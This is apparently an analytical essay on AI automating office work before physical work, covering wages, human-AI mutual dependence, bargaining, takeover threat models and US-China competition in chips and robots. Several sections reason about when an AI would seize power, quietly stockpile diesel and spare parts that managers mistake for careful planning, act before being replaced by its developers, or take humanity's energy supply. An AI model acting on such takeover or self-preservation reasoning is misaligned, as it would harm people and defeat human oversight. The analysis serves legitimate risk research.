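In Kording and Marinescu's model, automating office work pushes physical workers' pay up by making their work more valuable. A restaurant whose AI handles the marketing and food orders, for example, can get more out of each cook. But automation also pushes their pay down, because people who lose office jobs look for physical ones, and more workers then have to share the same kitchens, vans and tools.

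With Kording and Marinescu's main settings and a fixed amount of physical capital, the wage is proportional to (*Y*/*β*)^1.67, where *Y* is output and *β* is the share of workers in physical jobs. Wages rise only if output grows by a larger percentage than that share, which Kording and Marinescu put at about 30% today. If AI took every intelligence job and the displaced workers moved into physical work, output would have to rise to about 3.3 times its current level to keep wages where they are.

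In the model, wages first rise and then fall if the amount of AI stays fixed while it takes over more and more tasks. The paper presents this as a possibility, not a prediction, and a fixed amount of AI is hard to believe during a boom in data centres. In simulations where AI doubles every six months or every two years, wages rise and eventually level off because physical capacity is still limited. But wages again rise and then fall when AI doubles every two years and the elasticity of substitution is 1.33, since virtual services can then replace more of what physical workers provide. Doubling physical capital raises the peak in wages.

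In the model, automation can't lower wages unless the share of workers in intelligence jobs falls, so that share is worth watching. The shorter article mistakenly warns of a rise in the share.

Everyone in the model earns the same wage because workers can change jobs without difficulty. In reality, a software engineer can't become an electrician in a week. Korinek and colleagues account for this difficulty, and assume that AI automates only cognitive work, with no rapid progress in robotics. Their results for 2030, compared with a world without AI, are as follows.

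| Scenario | GDP | Pay in cognitive occupations | Pay in other occupations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | +1.6% | +0.4% | +1.1% |
| Substantial | +8.3% | −0.3% | +5.9% |
| Extreme | +32% | −11.5% | +34% |

Builders and electricians do very well in the extreme scenario because a richer economy increases demand for their work and few displaced office workers can compete with them yet. But 18% of cognitive workers are unemployed. Total labour income is only 0.5% higher than it would be without AI, while capital income is 81% higher, so labour's share of all income falls from 60% to 45%.

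The model's split between occupations is crude. It puts doctors, nurses and teachers in the cognitive group although much of their work is physical, so it probably overstates how exposed they are. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and stop at 2030 largely because they leave out robots.

Physical workers would keep these gains only as long as the lag lasted. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, studies an economy in which AI can eventually do all valuable work, given enough computing power. People with skills that AI can't yet copy may earn a large premium. Once AI can copy those skills, these workers' pay can't exceed the cost of the computing power needed to do the same job. Pay drops suddenly if the obstacle was a missing algorithm that somebody then finds, but adjusts gradually if it was a shortage of computing power. A breakthrough in robot control could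 therefore end a boom in electricians' pay within months, if there were enough robots to use it.

In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income eventually approaches zero, even though total wages stay above their pre-AI level. He writes that if half of us stopped working in that future, "we would not be missed", whereas the economy would collapse if that happened today.

### A lag of 80 years, or of 15

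*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) adds the paradox to Restrepo's model by assuming that physical tasks take far more computation than cognitive ones. In the model, AI can take over a type of work once the economy has enough computing power to replace all the human hours spent on it.

In Bara's example, humans work a billion hours a year. Replacing an hour of cognitive work takes 10¹⁴ operations, and replacing an hour of physical work takes 10²¹, ten million times as many. The economy starts with a supply of 10²² operations a year, which grows by about 22% annually. Automating cognitive work requires 10²³ operations a year, ten times the starting supply, which the economy reaches after 11.5 years. Automating physical work requires 10³⁰ operations a year, 100 million times the starting supply, which it reaches after 92 years.

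Those dates change greatly with the assumptions.

| Assumptions | Cognitive work automated after | Physical work automated after |
|---|---|---|
| Bara's example | 11.5 years | 92 years |
| Computing power triples every year | 2 years | 17 years |
| Physical work needs a thousandth as much computation | 11.5 years | 58 years |
| Both changes | 2 years | 10 years |

Tripling is a reasonable assumption, since the computing power that companies use to train AI has grown at about that rate. The assumed computing power for physical work looks high, at nearly 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second for each worker replaced. That is about 28 times Erdil's highest estimate for a human brain.

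The example also starts with too little computing power. Bara cites an estimate that the world's AI chips could perform 10²² operations a *second* in 2025, but the example uses 10²² a *year*. Correcting this would cut the time needed to automate physical work from 92 years to about six. It would also mean that in 2025 the world already had three million times the computing power needed to automate cognitive work. Either the example greatly underestimates the computing power that cognitive work needs, or something other than computing power was holding automation back. On the other hand, a billion hours is the work of only about 500,000 full-time employees. Covering the world's 330 million or so manufacturing employees would add about 32 years at Bara's growth rate.

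Changing the starting supply or the number of hours moves both dates equally, so the lag between them stays the same. The lag depends only on how much more computation physical work needs and how fast computing power grows. With Bara's ten-million-fold difference, the lag is about 81 years if computing power grows 22% a year and 15 years if it triples annually. If physical work needed only 100 times as much computation, the lag with annual tripling would be about four years. Nobody knows the true ratio, and the calculation leaves out the time it takes to build the robots.

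### When physical capacity grows

A reader of Kording and Marinescu's article raised the most important objection to the model, which is that AI could design robots and the factories to make them, so *P* would not stay fixed. In the example with equal weights, the ceiling is twice *P*, so it doubles whenever *P* does. If an automated economy could double its physical capacity every year or two, as Binder estimates, physical scarcity would limit how fast output grew but not how large it eventually became.

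Kording and Marinescu partly anticipate that robots could take over much physical work. They would then relabel the two sectors as a machine domain and a human domain, and whatever still needed people would be the scarce input. They doubt that robots will take over everything, because complex robots are expensive and regulation could raise their price further. The price of an industrial robot fell from over $100,000 in 1995 to about $20,000 in 2025, but the decline has slowed considerably.

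If only a small share of the work is left to people, it might limit output little. As a general rule, if people have to do a fraction *s* of the work, output can grow by a factor of 1/*s* before labour runs short. Binder's 20-fold growth with people still doing one task in 20 follows from this rule.

The same rule allows much less growth early in the lag. Epoch AI classified about 34% of American job tasks as possible to do remotely. If AI did all of those and nothing else, people would still have to do the other 66%, and output could grow only about 1.5-fold before labour ran short. Robots would have to take over most physical work before Binder's 20-fold figure applied. The displaced workers would also have to be able to do the remaining task, which is easier if it is tightening bolts than surgery.

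Growth can still be very fast for a while under these limits. *Full Automation is Unlikely and Unnecessary for Explosive Growth* accepts that the slowest-improving task sets the long-run growth rate in many economic models, but argues that partial automation can cause a temporary surge in growth. Even a few years of such growth could matter a great deal if superhuman AI arrived during that time.

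### Output and power

Even when scarce physical inputs limit how much a country can produce, a small advantage over its rivals can still be enough to make it dominant. Rome dominated the Mediterranean with an economy that was tiny by modern standards, because its rivals' economies were small too.

Suppose two countries each have a *P* of 1 and an elasticity of one half. The first has an *I* of 1 and produces 1. The second has an *I* of 100 and produces 1.98, nearly twice as much, though it is now so close to its ceiling that more intelligence would add almost nothing to its output. The second country might also plan better, break into its rival's computers or persuade its rival's allies to change sides, none of which requires higher output.

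Whoever controls an economy can also change what it makes. If weapons account for 3% of output, raising their share to 30% would mean ten times as many weapons without any economic growth. Factories would need new tools, and workers would have to cooperate. But an AI that already ran the budgets and placed the orders could begin this shift without waiting for an industrial explosion.

Scarcity does benefit the people on the physical side. In the example with an elasticity of one half, the physical sector's share of income rises from 50% when *I* is 1 to 91% when *I* is 10 and 99% when *I* is 100. But workers share that income with the owners of land, mines and power stations, and both groups receive it through banks and payrolls that AI may by then be running.

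## Who needs whom when AI runs the offices and people run the factories

Patel thinks people start with a lot of leverage because they own the capital and can do the physical work. But if AI takes over office work before physical work, the people who run the power stations will get their wages, shifts and spare parts through AI systems. Each side could then do the other serious harm by stopping work.

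The AI side could be a system acting for itself or a company that controls one. Most of the reasoning applies to both, but a company's directors also need food and electricity, and the police can arrest them.

### How long each side could hold out

AI depends most on electricity. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) reports that large data centres draw tens to hundreds of megawatts each, and that their demand swings fast enough to strain the grid. They also need cooling, water and optical cables. A data centre that loses its grid connection often has enough diesel for only a day or two. If every power worker walked out, much of the grid would probably fail within days or weeks, because nobody would deliver fuel, clear faults or replace broken parts.

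Chips last much longer. AI Impacts, a research group, puts the lifetime of the processors that run AI at about five to seven years. If their ages were evenly spread and each lasted six years, half would still work three years after the last chip plant closed. AI could also do more with the remaining chips by running smaller, more efficient versions of itself, as Planned Obsolescence points out. So a strike by Taiwanese chip workers would soon stop AI from growing, but would take years to shut down much of what already exists. Grid engineers and electricians could do far more damage in a week, although their knowledge is more common.

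How long people could last without AI depends on what they still know how to do by hand. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospitals postponed operations. Most organisations recovered within days, partly because technicians could go to each machine and delete the faulty file.

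People can keep trading through a payments failure for longer than one might expect. In 1970 an industrial dispute closed Ireland's main banks for about six months. People kept trading by writing cheques that nobody could clear until the banks reopened, and shopkeepers and publicans judged whose cheques were good. But Ireland had chequebooks, plenty of cash and shopkeepers who knew their customers. A modern city where most people pay by phone would run into trouble much sooner.

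People cope worst with losing electricity. *Takeover Not Required*, an essay by MIRI, a research institute that wants to stop the development of superintelligence, gives two examples. The 2003 blackout in north-eastern North America affected about 50 million people, lasted 29 hours and caused as many as 90 deaths. The 2021 Texas power failures killed about 700 people, though the state's official count was 246.

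The table gives rough estimates for a complete stoppage. Apart from the lifetime of chips, they are judgements from cases like these, not measurements.

| What stops | Who loses it | Time before serious damage | Stopgap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running and repairing the grid | AI, and people too | Days | Diesel, a few managers who can run the plant |
| Repairing cooling systems and servers | AI | Weeks to months | Spare machines, running fewer copies |
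| Making chips | AI | Years | More efficient software |
| Building data centres and power stations | AI | Growth stops, but existing systems keep running | None needed at first |
| Payments | People | Days to weeks | Cash, credit between people who know each other |
| Food and fuel logistics | People | Days | Telephone orders, last week's delivery list |
| Factory and grid software | People, and AI too | Hours to weeks | Manual controls, where they still exist |
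| Payroll, pensions and tax | People | Weeks | Paying everyone the same as last month |

Neither side can easily use its strongest leverage, the ability to shut down the electricity grid. If AI stopped running the grid, its own data centres would lose power. If grid workers blacked out a region to stop the AI, they would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps. Disconnecting only the data centres would hurt people less, unless the same servers also handled payments and food deliveries.

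Preparation can change who wins. In the winter of 1973–74, British miners' refusal to work overtime left power stations so short of coal that the government put most businesses on a three-day week. It then called an election over the dispute and lost. Ten years later the miners went on strike for almost a year and lost. The government had built up coal stocks beforehand, some pits kept working, and power stations burned more oil. An AI that ordered diesel and spare parts could stockpile them in the same way, and most managers would take this for careful planning. People could prepare too, by keeping cash, paper records and clerks who know how to use them.

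### A bargaining example

Suppose AI and people together produce output worth 100 a year. If cooperation ends, each side keeps only what it can produce alone. The gain from cooperating is 100 minus those two amounts. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard benchmark in economics, gives each side what it could produce alone plus half the gain, if the two bargain equally well. All the numbers below are invented.

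| Stage | AI alone | People alone | Gain from cooperating | AI gets | People get |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offices can still work without AI | 5 | 55 | 40 | 25 | 75 |
| Offices depend on AI, factories on people | 5 | 15 | 80 | 45 | 55 |
| Robots do much of the physical work | 45 | 15 | 40 | 65 | 35 |
| AI needs very few people | 80 | 15 | 5 | 82.5 | 17.5 |

Between the first and second stages, before any robots arrive, people's share falls from 75 to 55 because they have forgotten how to run their offices. It falls another 20 points between the second and third stages because AI depends on them less. In this example, keeping the ability to work without AI would help people as much as delaying the robots. If they could still produce 55 alone at the third stage, they would get 55 instead of 35.

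At the last stage, AI and people would have almost nothing to bargain over. AI could produce 85 alone, so it would gain nothing from a deal, and people would have only the 15 they could make for themselves.

The equal split overstates the share of whichever side would run out of food or fuel first. If AI could hold out for months at the second stage and people for only a week, AI might get three-quarters of the gain. AI would then receive 65 and people 35, the same split as if robots already did much of the work.

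Holding the total at 100 understates people's standard of living, because the economy would probably be growing. If it were ten times as large by the last stage, people's 17.5% share would be more than three times what they got at the second stage, but they would still have little say.

### How many people AI needs

One possible measure of this dependence is the number of people who sustain the AI population, which Cotra guesses is in the tens of millions today. In her debate with Lee, she framed the question as how many people could drop dead without affecting the AIs. She thinks it matters a great deal for judging takeover risk whether the number sustaining them is a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000. Once it falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced or willing helpers could be enough.

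A small group would be cheaper to pay than a large one, and easier to house, guard or threaten. Paying 30 million workers a million dollars a year each would cost $30 trillion, roughly what the American economy produces in a year. Paying 5,000 people the same would cost $5 billion, half of what OpenAI took in during the third quarter of 2026.

Those people's leverage depends on both how many of them there are and who could replace them. Cotra and Lee distinguish between needing specialists and needing anyone who can follow instructions through an earpiece. If AI needs 30 million workers and only 40 million people have the skills, a strike succeeds if just over a quarter of those 40 million refuse to work. If AI could direct any of 3 billion working adults, more than 99% would have to refuse. If it needed only 5,000 of those 3 billion, a strike would fail if one person in 600,000 was willing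 to help.

On the other hand, 5,000 irreplaceable specialists would be very powerful if they acted together, at least until AI could talk newcomers through the specialists' jobs.

Lee expects AI to need millions of people or more because the jobs are scattered. If a thousand people were enough, Lee adds, AI could manage with robots that broke down every week, since it could constantly repair or replace them. On this view, the number of people AI needs might stay high for a long time and then drop to zero quite suddenly, with only a short period in which AI depended on just a few.

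Cotra's count is also for an AI population that can keep growing, but an AI trying to survive a conflict could accept a much smaller one. It might need little more than a data centre, a power plant, a robot factory and enough capable robots to staff them. It could make chips by slower, simpler methods that no company would choose, because it would not have to compete on price. The number of people needed to keep an AI running through three hard years could be far below the number that supports today's industry, and nobody has carefully estimated either number.

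It would also be hard to tell when AI had stopped needing people. Planned Obsolescence predicts a period in which people still do odd tasks throughout the AI supply chain and nobody knows how irreplaceable they are. A cautious AI might wait longer than it needed to before doing without people, and people might think they still had leverage after they had lost it.

### Whether people could use their leverage

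People have to notice a conflict before they can use their leverage. AI Impacts argues that it may be hard to tell whether a superintelligent AI is lying about its goals, but much easier to see whether it is making chips or maintaining its own grid. Under uneven integration, such work would not be a useful warning sign, because companies would be paying for AI to learn exactly these jobs. A chip plant that needed fewer workers every year would rightly be seen as a commercial success.

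People would then have to act together. MIRI's essay argues that a worldwide shutdown of AI would be much harder to arrange than a brief national power cut, since many people would not believe in the threat. The essay's example is from 1931, when Thomas Edison died and the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for a minute instead.

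This is a good argument against relying on a worldwide shutdown, but smaller groups can also act. One grid operator can disconnect a data centre. Governments could go further, and *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes AI projects as relatively easy for rival states to sabotage. However, an AI with copies in many countries would survive the loss of a few sites. Local action could therefore win concessions from such an AI but not eliminate it.

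Switching AI off would also do more harm with every improvement. In another of MIRI's examples, a hospital that saves 100 lives a week starts saving 200 with AI. Removing the AI would only return the hospital to a level that everyone recently accepted, but 100 more patients would die each week. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make a similar point about finance, logistics and infrastructure. A government may keep the legal authority to switch a system off and still find the consequences unbearable. They think backup systems and people who keep their expertise would make a shutdown less harmful.

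*Some economics of artificial super intelligence* (2025), by the economist Henry Thompson, gives a simple model of when a threat to punish AI is believable. In the model, people punish an AI that steals from them only if they would lose less from punishing it than from the theft. An AI that understands this will trade when the threat is believable and steal when it isn't. Thompson accepts that people might sensibly tolerate some theft, as societies tolerate some crime.

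That tolerance is dangerous if the small seizures of power add up. Suppose switching the AI off would do people 100 units of harm and each seizure does them 10. Switching it off over any single seizure is not worth it, but 20 seizures do 200 units of harm. If people knew after the first that 19 more were coming, they would do better to respond immediately. Smaller punishments, such as limiting the AI's electricity or computing power, would help because they would do people little enough harm to be worth using every time.

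Finally, people would have to act before robots made their labour unnecessary. Cotra's dates imply a lag of about six years or less. If offices needed three years to relearn how to work without AI, people would have to start preparing within the first three. During that time, AI would be making them richer and might not have done anything alarming.

AI has a timing problem too, because killing everyone before it could sustain itself would be what AI Impacts calls "a form of potential murder-suicide". To be confident of surviving, the AI would have to test whether it could do every job in the supply chain, since even an engineer with perfect dexterity has to learn each one. A commenter on the AI Impacts post complained that it never tried to solve these problems from the AI's point of view and so missed obvious partial solutions. The criticism is fair, since an AI could store spare parts,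 keep some technicians alive or make do with fewer chips, but each of these would take time to prepare.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models the same dependence mathematically. Shocks repeatedly damage the AI population, and in one version only people can restore it. If the number of people falls, so does their ability to repair AI, and the AI population then declines and does them less harm. In that version, AI can't eliminate people without endangering itself. People lose this protection once AI can restore itself and grow quickly enough without them.

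All this suggests that a patient AI would wait, but AI companies keep replacing their models, so it might not have the chance. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that a company has a strong incentive to shut down or reprogram an AI that shares only 40% of its goals if a replacement would share 80%. Suppose that an attempt to seize power has a 20% chance of success today and a 90% chance in ten years, but the AI has only a 15% chance of still being in use by then. Waiting gives it a 13.5% chance of success overall, so it would do better to try now, even at the risk of wrecking its own supplies. The lag might not stop the AI from trying, even though it would make the attempt likely to fail.

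### Whether trade would keep the peace

Salib, who teaches law, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think people could give AI a better option than attacking. They start with a prisoner's dilemma in which people and AI each choose once whether to attack the other or leave it alone. If both attack, each gets 1,000. If both hold back, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and end up worse off than if they had held back.

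Salib and Goldstein propose that AIs and people make many small contracts rather than a treaty not to attack, because no court would be left to enforce the treaty after a successful attack. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power, for example, and a court could make either side pay if it broke the agreement. In their model, each side gains 3 from every completed trade, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could have got by attacking.

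For this to work, AI systems would need the rights to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. Salib and Goldstein would not give them rights to privacy, to copy themselves or to improve their own abilities, because these could quickly upset the balance of power. They also argue that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could deter it with fines.

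Some evidence suggests that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have a history of trading with each other have less conflict between the two groups today, and most research on wars finds that countries are less likely to fight if they trade more. But neither Hindu nor Muslim merchants could expect to build machines that would soon make the other group's work worthless.

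Such an expectation is a problem for the model. Salib and Goldstein assume that an attacker's *total* payoff is 5,000, however much it earned from trade beforehand. An AI that made 1,000 trades and then attacked would therefore give up the 3,000 it had already gained. If it could keep those earnings, it would have 8,000. It would then prefer peace only as long as it expected at least 1,667 more trades. At one trade a day, those would take about four and a half years, so an AI that expected to replace people within four years would have no reason to wait.

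Peace is harder to secure if the two sides value later trades less. If each trade were worth 0.1% less than the one before, an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and no number of trades would be enough, though Salib and Goldstein write that such discounting would generally just require more trades. They also acknowledge that their cooperative outcome depends on there being no fixed last round, and a lag with a foreseeable end might create one.

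They argue that AI might need people for much longer than the lag lasts. Even an AI that was better at everything could gain by hiring them, just as a lawyer who is good at tax returns may still pay an accountant. Their example is an AI whose only goal is to discover prime numbers. If it has too few chips, it would rather spend all of its computing power on primes than use some to steer repair robots, so it pays people to look after the servers.

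This works only if people don't use up whatever the AI is short of. People can live without chips, but they need energy. Salib and Goldstein accept that an AI short of energy would have a strong incentive to seize the world's power supply and "let humans starve in the dark". Such a shortage could easily happen during an industrial explosion, since electricity is the slowest industry to expand in Binder's model. They reply that a powerful AI might build fusion reactors and become short of chips again. That is possible, but people would have to survive until the reactors were running.

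The destruction a war would cause also gives both sides a reason to compromise. In another of Salib and Goldstein's examples, a war would destroy 20% of all resources and each side has an even chance of winning. Each can therefore expect 40% from fighting and should accept any peaceful share above that. But if AI became strong enough to win 95% of the time and a war would destroy only 2%, AI could expect about 93% from fighting and would offer people at most 7%. If people needed 10% to survive, no peaceful deal could work.

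*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) turns this into a general reply to the trade argument. Trade protects people only while the AI's dependence on them and the losses from conflict together exceed the share that people need. The gains from trade fall to zero as that dependence ends. An AI that neither needed people nor cared about them could also outbid them for land, energy and materials, leaving them worse off than before AI existed. In the bargaining example, the 15 that people could produce alone might then shrink to 5. The paper adds that growth would not solve this, because an indifferent AI would have no reason to provide even the tiny fraction of a huge economy that people might need.

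People could try to ensure that conflict would still seriously harm AI after AI stopped needing them. Salib and Goldstein suggest an off switch that works only some of the time, or an emergency system that would cripple production of advanced AI chips if people lost control. They think losing chip production might hurt AI much more than people, because most ordinary computing uses simpler hardware. The difference would be smaller under uneven integration, since a country whose payments and food deliveries ran on AI would also be threatening itself. The threat would also stop deterring AI once AI could rebuild the chip plants.

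Thompson is more hopeful about an AI that is too strong for people to punish. If it takes everything, people stop producing, so a patient AI takes only part, as a ruler does by taxing. Suppose it can either seize 100 now and 20 every year afterwards, or tax people 60 every year. By his formula, it chooses to tax if it values next year's income at least half as much as this year's. Thompson expects a machine that can live indefinitely to be very patient. But if the AI expects a 60% chance each year that the lag will end and robots will replace people, next year's tax is worth at most 40% as much to it as this year's, so it seizes everything now, however patient it is.

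If the AI planned to steal only once, people could produce just enough to live on and refuse to make more unless it paid in advance. Like a strike, this would be weak if the AI needed only a few willing helpers. Thompson thinks that once AI is self-sufficient, it would have little reason to steal but might still greatly harm people as a side effect, for example through pollution. He suggests paying it to stop, but people would need to have something it still wanted.

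The trade argument is strongest during the lag, when both sides have a lot to lose. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* allows that people would remain better off after losing their leverage if laws still bound AI. Trade might give people time to establish such laws. They would also need courts and police that could enforce a judgment against an AI without its help.

### How much cleverer AI would have to be

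In the crude model introduced earlier, which uses invented numbers, an outsider needed an intelligence edge above 8 to prevail, while an AI that already ran the offices needed only 2. That smaller edge might be enough to disrupt payments, steer a budget or win an argument in government.

Lasting independent control is harder, because the AI must also replace everything people do for it. Suppose this requirement adds 7 to the edge the AI needs while people run the factories. An AI in the offices would then need an edge above 9 for independence, and an outsider would need one above 15. If robots already did most physical work, the requirement might add only 1, and an AI in the offices would need an edge above 3. Uneven integration therefore makes disruption and influence much easier, but independence remains much harder than it would be in a fully automated economy.

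Ruling through people would fall in between. The AI would have to keep enough miners and electricians at work, but it would not have to replace them. If that added 3, the AI would need an edge above 5. It would add less if people could not feed themselves without the AI, and more if they could run their own offices and a few grid workers could still shut down its servers.

The AI would lack time, among other things, and extra intelligence can't always make up for that. Even with a brilliant plan for a mine, someone still has to dig it. But if people kept the AI in place, it could wait. If companies went on buying robots for ordinary commercial reasons, the edge it needed for independence would fall from 9 to 3 without the AI becoming any smarter.

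## When one country leads in AI and another in manufacturing

The strongest AI models in late 2026 are American, and the best Chinese ones are some months behind. But China installs far more factory robots than any other country and makes nearly all humanoid robots. If AI becomes superhuman before robots can do most physical work, the country with the best AI may not have the most factories.

### American computing power and Chinese robots

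Researchers often measure AI computing power in H100 equivalents, after a chip that the American company Nvidia began shipping in 2022.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots installed in 2025 | nearly 38,500 | 354,000 |
| Share of humanoids shipped, first half of 2026 | 5% at most | 95–97% |
| Leading AI chip company's output in 2026 | 23 million H100 equivalents (Nvidia) | 880,000 (Huawei) |
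| One very large AI data centre | about 1.1 million H100 equivalents (Colossus 2) | 81,000 (Huawei Horinger) |
| Capacity of all data centres | 56 gigawatts | over 24 gigawatts |

The industrial robot figures come from the International Federation of Robotics. Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026) gives the Chinese number, 59% of the world total, and *国际机器人联合会：中国蝉联全球工业机器人最大市场* (李, 2026) gives the American one. China leads in scale, but it has 166 industrial robots for every 10,000 manufacturing workers, a lower density than in the United States, according to The Robot Report. Foreign suppliers still provide 45% of the industrial robots China installs.

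China's share of humanoids is 95% by IDC's count and over 97% by TechNode's. China is also gaining ground in precision reducers, the gears that currently limit humanoid production. Epoch AI thinks Chinese reducer suppliers can improve their products far faster than the established Japanese firms because they are in the same industrial clusters as the robot makers and their customers.

The comparison of data centres comes from Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*. They measured the cooling equipment at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia from satellite images, used this to calculate how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee has about 14 times as much computing power. The Horinger estimate could be far from the true figure, but even if the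 site has 141,000 H100 equivalents, the top of the estimated range, Colossus 2 would have eight times as much computing power. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites that probably match or slightly exceed Horinger.

*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) reports that China has plenty of electricity and that its vast programme of building power plants could help it narrow the gap with the US in AI. But China lacks chips. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. American export controls keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China, and Chinese companies can't yet make enough of the fast memory that AI chips need. With only Chinese memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. So China does not lead in every kind of manufacturing, and the American lead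 in AI also depends on factories, many of them in Taiwan.

The gap in the computing power each country can use is smaller. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) puts the United States' share of the world's AI supercomputer performance at about three-quarters and China's at 15%, a ratio of five to one. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries. *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (ServerNews, 2026) puts this rented capacity at about 1 million H100 equivalents in 2026, more than Huawei will make that year, and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that the United States has only a little over twice as much capacity as China across data centres of all kinds.

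### What a head start is worth

A superhuman AI might design a better drone overnight, but an army can't fly it until a factory makes it. A lead in AI therefore turns into physical power only as fast as a country can build and run factories. In Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI but still achieve industrial dominance.

Binder gives an example of how much timing could matter. If an automated economy doubles its output every year, a country with a two-year head start doubles its output twice before its rival begins, giving it four times the rival's output. If doubling takes two years, the same head start allows only one doubling, giving it twice the rival's output. In general, the leader has 2^(*h*/*d*) times the rival's output, where *h* is the head start and *d* is the doubling time.

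| Head start | Doubling every year | Every two years | Every three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| 1 year | 2 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 2 years | 4 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 4 years | 16 | 4 | 2.5 |

These ratios assume that the two countries start equal. In 2025 China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States. If that were a fair measure of their starting positions, the United States would need 3.2 doublings to draw level, or a little over three years at one doubling a year. The robot count probably exaggerates China's advantage, because an automated economy would also need chips. But a lead of a few months in AI would not make up for a gap anywhere near that size.

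The head start also has to be in physical automation. Suppose an American company develops superhuman AI a year before any Chinese company, and robots that can do most physical work arrive six years later. China would have five years to catch up in AI before the doublings began. The American lead would survive only if the company used its AI to stay ahead, or to get robots working sooner.

### Whether authoritarian states would build faster

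MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that authoritarian states might grow faster because they can impose a higher savings rate and ignore environmental rules. This could shift power away from democracies.

Binder's growth rates suggest that a country might overcome a late start by saving more. Suppose a democracy reinvests half its output and its economy doubles every 20 months. A dictatorship starts two years later from the same size, reinvests everything and doubles every year. Three years after the dictatorship starts, both economies have grown eightfold, and the dictatorship then pulls ahead.

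Environmental rules could have a similar effect. If giving up fossil fuels lengthened a country's doubling time to two years, and the country started two years before a rival that burned coal and gas freely, the rival would catch up in another two years.

*Regimes and industrialization* uses data from most countries over 200 years and concludes that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do significantly better than democracies. It argues that autocratic leaders differ from democratic ones in their sources of support, security threats and policy tools, and that these differences favour heavy industry. Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025) argues that China has also fostered innovation while keeping political control, which few observers expected twenty years ago.

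But the advantage from higher savings should shrink as economies grow. If American output grew eightfold while consumption stayed the same, consumption would fall from about four-fifths of output to a tenth, and a democracy could reinvest nearly as much as a dictatorship. Voters seem unlikely to accept flat living standards during such a boom, but their consumption could rise somewhat and still leave most of the output for investment.

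China's speed at building factories may also come more from experienced builders and nearby suppliers than from its form of government. Tesla, an American company, benefited from that speed when it went from breaking ground in Shanghai to trial production of cars in eight months.

### Better AI in existing factories

A country with better AI might not need the most factories if AI-directed human labour gave it close to the tenfold gain that Forethought estimates.

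Suppose, with invented numbers, that country A's factories produce 1 and country B's produce 3. If A's AI raises its output tenfold and B has nothing similar, A produces 10 to B's 3. If the gain is only 2.7-fold, as under the more cautious assumptions discussed earlier, A remains slightly behind. And if A's gain is tenfold but B has somewhat weaker AI that raises its own output fivefold, B produces 15 to A's 10. A lead in AI therefore outweighs a lead in manufacturing only if the gain from AI is large and much greater than the rival's.

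Chinese models are only months behind, so computing power may matter more than model quality. Watching and instructing tens of millions of workers in real time would take a great many chips, and China is short of them.

The country leading in AI could also use its allies' factories. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson imagines American AI telling German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Germany would then have the robots, and later generations would probably be built there too. Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if the US has a big lead in AI, because most of the world's workers and factories are elsewhere.

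Who profited would depend on competition among AI companies. A single American AI company could charge monopoly prices and take most of the gains, but if several companies offered similar AI, the German factory owners might keep most of them. The American government could forbid such sales to keep the technology at home, but American AI companies would lose a lot of revenue, and Chinese companies might take their customers.

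### Time to respond

A slow physical build-up would give rivals more warning than a sudden leap in AI. Cottier and Bye could tell that Huawei's buildings were in use because moving cooling fans left coloured traces in satellite images. New mines, power stations and robot factories would be at least as visible, whereas a much better model could run in an existing data centre without changing how the building looks.

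Rivals could use that time to restrict exports. Controls on chips and chipmaking equipment have already slowed Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to use up its stockpile of foreign parts during 2026. But governments can loosen these controls. According to *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

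China can restrict exports too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States had to resume sales of Nvidia chips to get China to restart shipments of vital supply-chain materials. In that case, control of physical inputs helped China obtain computing power it lacked.

A stockpile of imported parts would run out sooner if robot production grew. If a country stored enough gears to build robots for two years at today's rate, and production then doubled every year, the gears would run out in about 15 months.

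Alliances could add much more capacity. Davidson notes that the United States and its allies already account for over half of world GDP. But they are much weaker in robots. The United States, Japan and Germany together installed fewer than 100,000 industrial robots in 2025, less than a third as many as China. Installations fell by 19% in Japan and 8% in Germany. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that they fell by 11% across the European Union.

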